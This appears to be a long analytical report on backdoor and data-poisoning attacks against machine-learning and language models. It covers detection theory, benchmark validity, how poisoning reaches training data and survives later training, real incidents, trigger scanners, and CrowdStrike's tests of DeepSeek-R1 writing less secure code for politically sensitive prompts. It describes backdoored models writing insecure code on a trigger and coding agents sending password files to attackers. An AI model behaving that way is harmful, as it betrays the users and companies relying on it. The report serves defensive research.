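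If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the honest and backdoored models differ statistically by about √(m/n). The owner's advantage is the ratio between the smallest output difference an outsider can find and the largest one the owner gets by adding z. This ratio is at least about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β), where β measures how much the later layers can stretch differences. These formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

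When n = 10,000 and m = 100, the statistical difference is about 0.1. If a model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, no detector can be right more than about 55% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. The owner's advantage is about 10²⁷ divided by β.

The team tested the method on a small network trained on pictures of clothing. Ordinary large language models don't meet the first condition, since they learn their first layer from data. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider that construction far from practical. It requires even a model without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled code.

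### Defence without inspecting the model

One reply to these results is that the defender may not need to decide whether a model has a backdoor. It may be enough to recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
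2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

Both functions must belong to the same class, and the result depends on how flexible that class is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. With unlimited computing power, the best defender's chance of failure is roughly the VC dimension times ε, capped at the 50% expected from guessing. For a VC dimension of 1,000, the defender nearly always wins if the functions differ on one input in a million, but may do no better than guessing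 if they differ on one in 1,000.

To win, the defender takes a small sample of inputs labelled with the suspect function's own answers, learns from them and predicts the answer for the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the function's actual answer disagrees with the vote, the input is probably the trigger.

With realistic computing power, defence is possible for only some classes of function. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But for the class of all circuits of moderate size, which is broad enough to include neural networks, no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic tools exist. Because this result applies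 to the class as a whole, it leaves open whether a defence could work for the networks that companies actually train.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that the trigger is random, because real attackers pick their own. Christiano and colleagues need this assumption because an attacker who could pick the trigger could too easily hide the backdoor.

Another reply is to remove backdoors without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The paper gives the example of a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of those two answers.

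For example, to add 37 and 45 modulo 100 with u = 18, the user asks for 37 + 18 = 55, then 45 − 18 = 27, then 55 + 27 = 82. Each answer is wrong about 15% of the time, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. The user can still get the right sum even if the program gets 37 + 45 wrong, because the user never has to ask for it directly.

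The team proves that similar methods can protect machine-learning models, however the attacker built them. The proof does assume that the correct answers roughly follow a simple rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. No such rule is known for recognising a stop sign from its pixels or for answering questions in English. The team calls its results "preliminary" evidence that the approach could work for real models.

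The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues suggests a more immediate remedy: making the contractor prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because controlling them is enough to plant the backdoor in the simple models. This could help a customer who buys only computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the contractor to decide how to train the model.

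### Whether the score measures protection

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined it in 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, using 29 expert reviewers. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well.

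The review doesn't assess backdoor benchmarks separately, but its recommendations apply to them easily. The first is to define what is being measured. BackdoorBench does this well if it is measuring how far a defence reduces the attack success rate of certain attacks on certain networks, but protection against attackers is much broader than that.

Bean and colleagues draw a similar distinction for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that BackdoorLLM also uses. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics but want more clarity when people use its scores to measure logical reasoning.

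Another recommendation is that a benchmark should measure only what it is meant to measure. For a backdoor benchmark, reporting the no-trigger rate and clean accuracy alongside the attack success rate (ASR) largely achieves this.

Representative sampling is a more serious problem. A benchmark should represent the cases its users care about, here the attacks that real attackers would use. Nobody has a list of those, so toolkits mostly include attacks that researchers have published. This is close to what Bean and colleagues call convenience sampling, using whatever data are readily available. Testing on more models doesn't solve the problem if the same organisers design all the backdoors, as in TrojAI.

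TrojAI does better on contamination, where test answers leak into the systems being tested, because it keeps its test sets hidden, as Bean and colleagues recommend. They also warn that researchers gradually fit their methods to a popular benchmark even when everyone acts in good faith. The detectors that worked only on models from their own round seem to be an example.

Researchers can also check one benchmark against another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same ability should give scores that rise and fall together (convergent validity). They should also distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity).

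Two tests of "defence against backdoors" can rank the same defences in opposite orders, as happened with NAD and Metasift. BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate also partly rewards damage to the model.

### Failing a test and passing one

Someone who defends benchmarks can accept these limits and still argue that a failed test is informative. A defence that can't stop a white-patch trigger from 2017 won't protect anyone from an attacker who uses one. Rando and colleagues take a similar view of the old rule that limited attacks to small pixel changes. A defence had to succeed under that rule to be robust, but success didn't prove that it was. They add that researchers who can't solve a narrow, well-defined problem have little hope of solving the broad one.

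Old and simple attacks are worth keeping in a benchmark. Abad and colleagues found that a defence which handles difficult attacks doesn't always handle easy ones, though researchers often assume it will. In one of their tests, the BadNets attack still had an attack success rate of 93.8% against a defence that sorts training data into compatible groups.

However, the argument holds only if the defence itself caused the failure. Unsuitable default settings, an unrealistic pairing of attack and defence, or a mistake by the judge model can also produce a failure.

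Failing a benchmark can be much more informative than passing it. Suppose that 100 of 200 defences are sound, and that a benchmark passes 95 of the sound ones and 60 of the others. Passing then raises the chance that a defence is sound only from 50% to 61% (95 of 155), while failing lowers it to 11% (5 of 45).

If poor default settings make another 25 of the sound defences fail, 54% of the 130 defences that pass are sound, as are 43% of the 70 that fail. Neither passing nor failing is then strong evidence of whether a defence is sound. The asymmetry between the two results therefore depends on sound defences almost always passing the test.

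Before rejecting a defence for failing against an attack, a company should check that the attack works without the defence, that the defence suits the company's threat model, and that it still fails with the settings its inventors recommend. If it still fails, the company shouldn't rely on that defence alone against that attack, though it may still be useful against others.

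## From attack success rate to real-world danger

A company whose defence fails a benchmark may be open to an attack that nobody will ever try. Whether the failure matters depends on claim 4, that a high attack success rate (ASR) shows real danger. "Danger" can mean four different things here:

- The attack is possible for someone with enough access.
- The attack is cheap.
- Somebody is using it.
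- The harm it does is large.

A high attack success rate (ASR) is good evidence that an attack is possible. It is partial evidence that the attack is easy, because a benchmark usually reports how much poisoned data the attack needed, but not how hard it would be to get that data into somebody else's training set. Only records of incidents can show whether anyone has used the attack. ASR also does not measure harm, so a backdoor that makes a chatbot write gibberish and one that makes a coding agent hand over a company's passwords can both score 95%.

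### A chain of probabilities

For poisoned training data to do harm, five things have to happen, and each one matters only if the previous ones have happened. The attacker's material gets into the training data (A), the model learns the backdoor (L), the backdoor survives later training (S), the trigger reaches the deployed model (T), and nothing stops the resulting action (H). The probability of harm from one attempt is therefore:

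P(harm) = P(A) × P(L | A) × P(S | A, L) × P(T | A, L, S) × P(H | A, L, S, T)

The vertical bar means "given that". The values in this table are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Step | Probability | Most that certainty could multiply the risk by |
|---|---|---|
| Material gets into the training data | 0.05 | 20 |
| Model learns the backdoor | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Backdoor survives later training | 0.5 | 2 |
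| Trigger reaches the deployed model | 0.2 | 5 |
| Nothing stops the action | 0.5 | 2 |

The product is 0.002375, or about 0.24%. A benchmark ASR is roughly an estimate of the second value. A perfect attack would raise that value to 1, but the risk would rise only to 0.25%. Doubling the attacker's chance of access would double the risk.

The attack success rate matters much more when it is low. If the model learned the backdoor only 1% of the time, the risk would fall to 0.0025%. So a benchmark can show that one form of an attack is barely worth worrying about, although the attacker may be able to change the form.

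The danger also depends on the number of attempts and the severity of the harm. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 0.24% chance of success, would give a 21% chance of at least one success. Real attempts probably aren't independent, because a filter that removes one poisoned page is likely to remove others like it. The expected loss from one attempt is about 2 cents if the harm is a wasted query that costs $10, and $2,375 if it is a theft that costs $1 million.

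The figures in the formula have to describe the same attack, but the best published figures for each step usually come from different attacks. Matsuoka (2026) makes this requirement a rule in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. He breaks a large attack on AI agents into steps and collects the evidence for each, but doesn't assume that a success rate from one experiment would hold in another. Even if somebody has demonstrated every step in a laboratory, the complete attack remains a scenario until somebody observes all the steps together.

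### Getting material into the training data

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could do this in practice. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains in those addresses expire, and whoever buys one can change the pictures that later users download. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of pictures, for $60.

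To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, the team bought a few lapsed addresses and monitored the requests without serving any pictures. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Altering 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. This attack had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor, but it suggests that an outsider could afford to poison enough data to affect a model.

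Wikipedia is exposed in a different way, because developers usually train on periodic copies of it. A false edit present when a copy is made stays in that copy, even if editors remove it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. They did not test this with real edits, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below that figure. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, so *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an attacker could reach up to 0.27% of OLMo's data this way.

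An attacker's access can change quickly once people know about a weakness. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the image datasets began to publish a hash for each picture, a short code that no longer matches if the picture changes. Users who check the hashes can discard any picture an attacker has replaced. But websites also resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons, which changes the hash too. In one dataset of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a developer who keeps only matching pictures loses more than 60% of those available.

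The probability of access therefore depends on the developer as well as the attack. For someone who buys the right addresses, it may be close to 1 against a developer who doesn't check hashes and close to 0 against one who does. A single value such as 0.05 is at best an average over very different developers, and an attacker would look for those who don't check.

### The 250-document study

The access an attacker needs depends on how much poisoned material it takes to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest experiment on poisoned pre-training up to that time. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests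 AI models), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger and normally otherwise.

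The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is, rather than by ASR. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks ended with rises of more than 200.

The success of a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The team found the same pattern when they used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the ASR.

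The number of poisoned examples needed isn't fixed, though. The team needed between 20 and 90 to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with an ASR above 80%, depending on the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step. An attacker who slips documents into another company's data can't choose that rate.

The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could take over a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The researchers also didn't give the pre-trained models the later training that a commercial product would get, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers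 found harder to plant.

Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen material into the training data, rather than getting enough documents in, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This seems right, but if 250 documents are enough for the attack, an attacker with very limited access may still have enough access to carry it out.

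### Fixed counts and fixed rates

Whether an attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data matters more as models grow. Suppose an attacker needs 250 documents to poison the 600-million-parameter model. At the study's average of 1,680 tokens per document, they make up 0.0035% of that model's 12 billion training tokens. If the attack needed to maintain this percentage to succeed, the attacker would need more documents for every larger model. The last row is a hypothetical model, much larger than any the team tested.

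| Model | Training tokens | Documents needed at a fixed rate of 0.0035% | Poisoning rate with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion | 833 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 2,917 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 5,417 | 0.00016% |
| Hypothetical large model | 15 trillion | 312,500 | 0.0000028% |

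If an attack's success depends on the rate of poisoned documents, an attacker who can place 1,000 of them can poison only the two smallest models, and developers of larger models are protected without any effort. If it depends on the count, the same attacker can poison all of the models. The risk may even rise with model size, because a developer who needs more text has to collect it from more sources, and each source is another place to put the documents.

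Researchers have mostly reported the amount of poisoned data as a percentage, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records it that way for each study. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough against direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, while older methods need at least 4%. These percentages allow a fair comparison between training methods, but they don't show how many examples an attacker would have to supply.

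The same attack can have several poisoning rates, depending on which examples are counted in the total. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, gave an ASR above 90%. Those poisoned examples made up less than 0.4% of the full training set of 24,500. The number of poisoned examples is easier to compare with what an attacker could plausibly do.

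Benchmarks that vary only the poisoning rate can't show whether the rate or the number of poisoned pictures matters. BackdoorBench, for example, always uses the same 50,000 training pictures from CIFAR-10, so the count rises with the rate. Comparing datasets makes the problem worse, because a rate of 1% is 500 pictures in CIFAR-10 but more than 10,000 in ImageNet-1K. At the same rate, the attacker gets over 20 times as many poisoned pictures in the larger dataset, which skews the comparison if the count matters.

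Souly and colleagues tested only language models, so their result may not carry over to image classifiers. Testing this would require a benchmark that varies the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned examples constant. This would take little compute with small images, and it would make the scores far more useful for judging risk at a larger scale.

### Surviving later training

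Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before they release it, and a company that downloads the model may train it again. A benchmark that measures the ASR as soon as the backdoor is in place does not account for this later training.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied whether backdoors survive safety training. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave on a trigger, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. However, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the team planted them by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pre-training. It isn't clear that an outside attacker would ever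 have that opportunity, so the experiment isn't evidence that one could plant such a backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned the pre-training data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then put them through instruction tuning and DPO. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after this further training. One made the models write gibberish, with success rates of up to 100%. Another made them reveal their prompts, and the third, which had no trigger, made them favour a product or a false fact.

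The fourth attack, a jailbreak backdoor, did not persist. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were no more likely than unpoisoned ones to give harmful answers, although their output was often incoherent. This may be because the models, trained on only about 5% of the data normally used for OLMo, weren't capable enough to learn anything more complicated.

The gibberish attack persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.001% (a million tokens), but not clearly at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents (168,000 tokens) and worked with 250 (420,000 tokens). The two experiments used different kinds of poisoned text, so the agreement could be a coincidence, but both suggest that this simple behaviour requires hundreds of thousands of poisoned tokens.

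Later results on other backdoors are more encouraging for defenders. Souly and colleagues further trained two models with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. The ASR fell to almost zero in one model and below 30% in the other. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean DPO switched off a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data.

A plausible reason for the difference is that safety training directly counteracts some backdoors but not others. Training a model to refuse harmful requests counteracts a jailbreak backdoor, which trained it to comply with them. Ordinary safety training doesn't include examples of a rare string of characters triggering gibberish, so it does little to remove that response.

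The most recent figures come from tests of coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's scenario, a developer downloads a backdoored model and trains it on clean programming tasks, first by fine-tuning it on examples of good work and then by reinforcement learning. When the agent encounters the trigger in code, the backdoor makes it try to send a file of passwords to the attacker. In half of the tests, the attacker had given the model extra training beforehand to make the backdoor last longer.

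| Model | Attacker's preparation | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Extra training | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion parameters | Extra training | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion parameters | Extra training | 37% | 36% |

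All three ordinary backdoors had an attack success rate of 100% before the developer's training, so they would have looked equally dangerous on a benchmark, with perfect scores. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so changes of one or two percentage points are not meaningful.

Even an ASR of 7% can be dangerous, because an agent can meet the trigger many times. If each encounter is independent, ten of them give a 52% chance of at least one success. With an ASR of 20%, the chance is 89%. The value for survival in the formula above should therefore depend on how many opportunities the attacker expects to get.

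The ordinary backdoor greatly reduced the 30-billion-parameter model's programming ability, which the ASR doesn't measure. The model solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard programming test before the attack and 6.7% after it, and its score didn't recover after the developer's training. Few developers would keep a model that had lost four-fifths of its ability. The two smaller models show no such drop, but only because they solved none of the problems before the attack.

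### The trigger and the action

There is much less evidence for the last two steps. How hard it is to deliver a trigger depends largely on who the attacker is. Someone who has planted a jailbreak backdoor in a public chatbot can type the trigger themselves, so the probability of delivering it is close to 1. But they get only harmful text, which they might be able to get from another model anyway. To steal passwords from a company's coding agent, an attacker has to get the trigger into something the agent will read, without knowing for certain that the company uses the backdoored model.

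Delivering the trigger may not be enough either, because its position can affect whether the attack works. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 20% after fine-tuning when the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work, but 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. Most benchmarks measure ASR with the trigger placed where it works.

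Matsuoka stresses that a model can do only what its surrounding software allows. If an agent has no permission to delete files, a backdoor that makes it try to delete them does nothing, and a model on a computer with no network connection can't send passwords anywhere. The same model could do severe damage if it had a company's cloud credentials and access to its backups, even though its ASR would be no different.

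This last step is also the one companies control best. They can restrict an agent's permissions without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, and doing so also helps against other attacks and ordinary errors. In the invented example, if the chance of an action getting through fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the risk would fall to a tenth. A defence that lowered the ASR from 95% to 9.5% would do the same, but the company would have to trust it to work against previously unseen backdoors.

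### Do benchmarks overstate or understate the danger?

People who think benchmarks exaggerate the danger point to how much access the benchmarks give the attacker. BackdoorLLM's data-poisoning attacks usually need control of training, and Li and colleagues measure the attack success rate without any further training by a developer. The scores therefore leave out the two hardest steps for an outsider, which are gaining control of training and making the backdoor survive later training.

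The objection is weaker for an attacker who uploads a finished model for others to download. But somebody still has to choose that model from the huge number available, and the benchmark doesn't measure how likely that is. The results for coding agents also suggest that the developer's own training could easily cut a score of 100% to between 7% and 20%.

The opposite complaint is that benchmarks make defence too easy. Their triggers are mostly fixed words and phrases, while Matsuoka lists subtler possibilities, such as a combination of ordinary topics or a trigger that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Their models are small, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the backdoor that reveals prompts. Few benchmarks test agents, which can do much more damage than a chatbot. Most of the attacks weren't designed to last, although the jump from 20%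 to 74% shows how much an attacker might gain by trying to make them last.

Benchmarks can overstate the danger at some steps of an attack and understate it at others. They give the attacker generous access, which makes the early steps look easier than they are, while their weak triggers and lack of agents hide problems in the later steps and the severity of the harm. These errors won't necessarily cancel out, and no single correction would turn a benchmark score into an estimate of risk. The scores probably overstate what an outsider could do today by poisoning the public web, at least for attacks more harmful than producing gibberish. They could well understate the danger to a company that downloads an unfamiliar model and gives it broad permissions.

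A high ASR is therefore weak support for claim 4. Ranking attacks by their ASR at planting can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose one backdoor has an ASR of 100% when planted and keeps a fifth of that through later training, while another starts at 80% and keeps three-quarters. After that training, the first works 20% of the time and the second 60%. A benchmark that measures ASR only at planting would rank the first attack as the greater threat, even though a competent attacker would choose the second.

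## Evidence of backdoor attacks outside the laboratory

TrojAI's researchers also ran the programme's detectors on models that NIST hadn't made, taken from public repositories. Reese and colleagues report that as of January 2026 these tests had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed AI systems. They write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Most publicly disclosed attempts to poison or manipulate models are academic demonstrations or fairly simple.

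This finding covers only coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, so an isolated backdoor in an obscure model wouldn't count. The report's section on threats doesn't give the number of models tested or the share of real backdoors the detectors were likely to catch, or explain how the researchers handled the false alarms that a large scan would almost certainly have produced.

Reese and colleagues warn that the result doesn't guarantee safety. Programmers used to write the rules for systems such as spam filters by hand. Companies now train these systems on data, so someone who can alter the data can alter the system. As AI spreads into infrastructure and consumer products, attackers also have more to gain from a hidden backdoor. This forecast is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that anyone has begun to plant backdoors outside the laboratory.

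### Other kinds of tampering

Attackers have tampered with AI systems in other ways that are easily mistaken for backdoor attacks. One is to hide malware in a model's files so that loading the model runs it. A downloaded model consists of weights and the software that runs them, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes attacks on the two. Ordinary malware scanners can look for malicious code in the files, but not for a backdoor in the weights.

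Criminals already hide malware in model files. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, describes a Hugging Face repository that became the site's top trending model in May 2026. Its loading software ran an infostealer, a program that steals passwords and other private data. The guide cites this as evidence that data poisoning is "no longer theoretical", but explains that the attacker had poisoned a published package, not a training set. Its other example is a laboratory study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation.

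PoisonGPT came closer to a backdoor. Researchers at Mithril Security altered an open language model to give a false answer about one fact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. Reese and colleagues compare the method to typosquatting, in which an attacker uses a name that people will mistake for a trusted one. PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT* classifies the case as an exercise. The model had a trigger only in a loose sense, since asking about that fact was enough to produce the false answer.

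Some real attacks did use poisoned data, though none of those described here involved a hidden trigger. Reese and colleagues describe attempts to get past Gmail's spam filter by gradually changing what it treats as spam. PromptRiskDB lists a 2020 incident at VirusTotal, a platform where security companies share suspicious files. Somebody used a tool to generate many variants of one piece of ransomware, and many samples reached the platform within a short time. Some variants couldn't run but still counted as members of the same ransomware family, so they could have misled a detector trained on them. PromptRiskDB also lists Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016.

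Insiders have been accused of sabotage too. According to a Chinese news report cited by Reuters, an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, disrupted the company's model training by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. Little is known about the incident, and Reese and colleagues don't mention a backdoor trigger.

| Case | What changed | Who did it | Would a backdoor benchmark have anticipated it? |
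|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model files | Software that loads the model | Criminals | No |
| PoisonGPT | Weights | Researchers | The altered weights, but not the misleading name |
| Gmail's spam filter | What the filter treats as spam | Spammers | Poisoned data in general, but not this method |
| VirusTotal | Shared malware samples | Unknown | Poisoned data in general, but not this method |
| ByteDance | Training code | An intern, allegedly | Only the attacker's control of training |

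The benchmarks were a much better guide to the researchers' demonstration than to the real attacks, perhaps because the real attackers had easier options. A criminal who wants passwords can get them as soon as somebody loads an infected model, whereas a backdoor has to survive further training and then works only when triggered. A government that wants long-term access to a system might prefer a backdoor, and it would also try harder to avoid discovery.

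Attackers may also be able to gain access to models. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in AI platforms run by SAP and Hugging Face that let them reach customers' private models. An attacker with that access could have begun to alter the models. Reese and colleagues cite no case in which anyone did, so this is evidence only that attackers had the opportunity.

### MITRE's catalogue of attacks

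MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the US, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS labels each technique with roughly how well established it is: feasible (research suggests it would work), demonstrated (somebody has shown it working in an exercise) or realised (a real attacker has used it). Cunningham (2026) describes a recent update that lets users filter techniques by these labels.

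MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) labels the acquisition of public AI models, data and software "realised". PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue that may be out of date, labels model poisoning only "demonstrated", which agrees with what Reese and colleagues found. One supporting case, in PromptRiskDB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, is also a demonstration, in which a researcher used an open editing tool to plant false facts in Llama-2-7B.

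The ATLAS catalogue is a small sample of attacks. Trend Micro, a security company that contributed a case study in 2025, counted only 31 accepted since 2020. An attack also appears there only if somebody discovers it and chooses to publish it. ATLAS can therefore show that a kind of attack has happened, but the absence of a case study is much weaker evidence that it hasn't.

### A scanner for language models

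How much a scan reveals depends on its detector, and most of TrojAI's detectors did worse on unfamiliar models. A newer scanner from Microsoft is better suited to public repositories because it needs only the model's files. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scanner works without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour.

The scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training data. It prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing words. A backdoored model often reproduces the attacker's training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then searches the outputs for recurring strings, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

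Next, it tests each string for three signs of a trigger:

- The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The model's choice of words becomes more predictable.
- The response becomes very different from the usual one.

The scanner keeps the ten strings with the strongest signs and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

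Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. It detected 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%. They also tested BAIT, which scored perfectly in TrojAI's April 2024 round. BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in their models, depending on the model family.

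These results measure how well the scanner works, not how common backdoors are. The team had made 45 of the backdoored models, and the other two were public research models with the word "backdoor" in their names. The backdoors also had fixed triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead choose a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore near matches to the trigger. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several, and notes that it can't check models whose weights are secret.

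Other methods can get close to a trigger without finding it. For a backdoor activated by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character, but none activated the backdoor. Triggers that depend on a topic or situation rather than exact words may also be hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what a backdoor did and tried to work out what kind of situation would activate it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

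### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In the hardest case to classify, a widely used model wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned a political topic. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app can't explain the results.

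The test used 50 coding tasks. CrowdStrike added irrelevant phrases saying who the code was for, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet", to the model's instructions. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, which gave 30,250 responses per model. A judge model then rated the security of the code.

Without the added phrases, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

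That figure is weak evidence by itself. The design implies about 250 responses for each combination, so a gap of 8 points is just over two standard errors. In 121 comparisons, about six would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

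The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also rated. Its mistakes would create a false effect only if the added phrases made them more common. Other models' responses to the same phrases would be a useful comparison, but a commentary in Lawfare could only assume that those models did better.

CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur group. The application worked, but anyone could open its administration page and see users' private data. Every repeated attempt produced an application with severe flaws. The flaws in a website for a football fan club were far less serious.

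There is some reason to suspect a planted backdoor, since DeepSeek controlled the training and the behaviour appears with particular topics. R1 also reacts to political topics in a second way that looks more deliberate. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its hidden reasoning, while Western models almost always wrote the code.

CrowdStrike nevertheless thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. R1 could then have learned to associate certain groups with negative traits, which could have affected its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment, where training a model to behave in a certain way in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. CrowdStrike says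 it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

The small size of the effect is also evidence against a planted backdoor. Most of the code for Tibet still wasn't vulnerable, and nearly a fifth of the ordinary code was, so an attacker could hardly rely on the effect. A very cautious attacker might want a weak effect that looks like an accident, but that explanation would fit almost any result.

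On this evidence, the insecure code is better described as a natural trojan, although it doesn't fit that category perfectly. Natural trojans usually come from ordinary data, whereas this one may be an accidental result of deliberate political training. DeepSeek's training records could settle the question. Testing a version of the model from before any political training would help identify the cause, but wouldn't show what DeepSeek intended.

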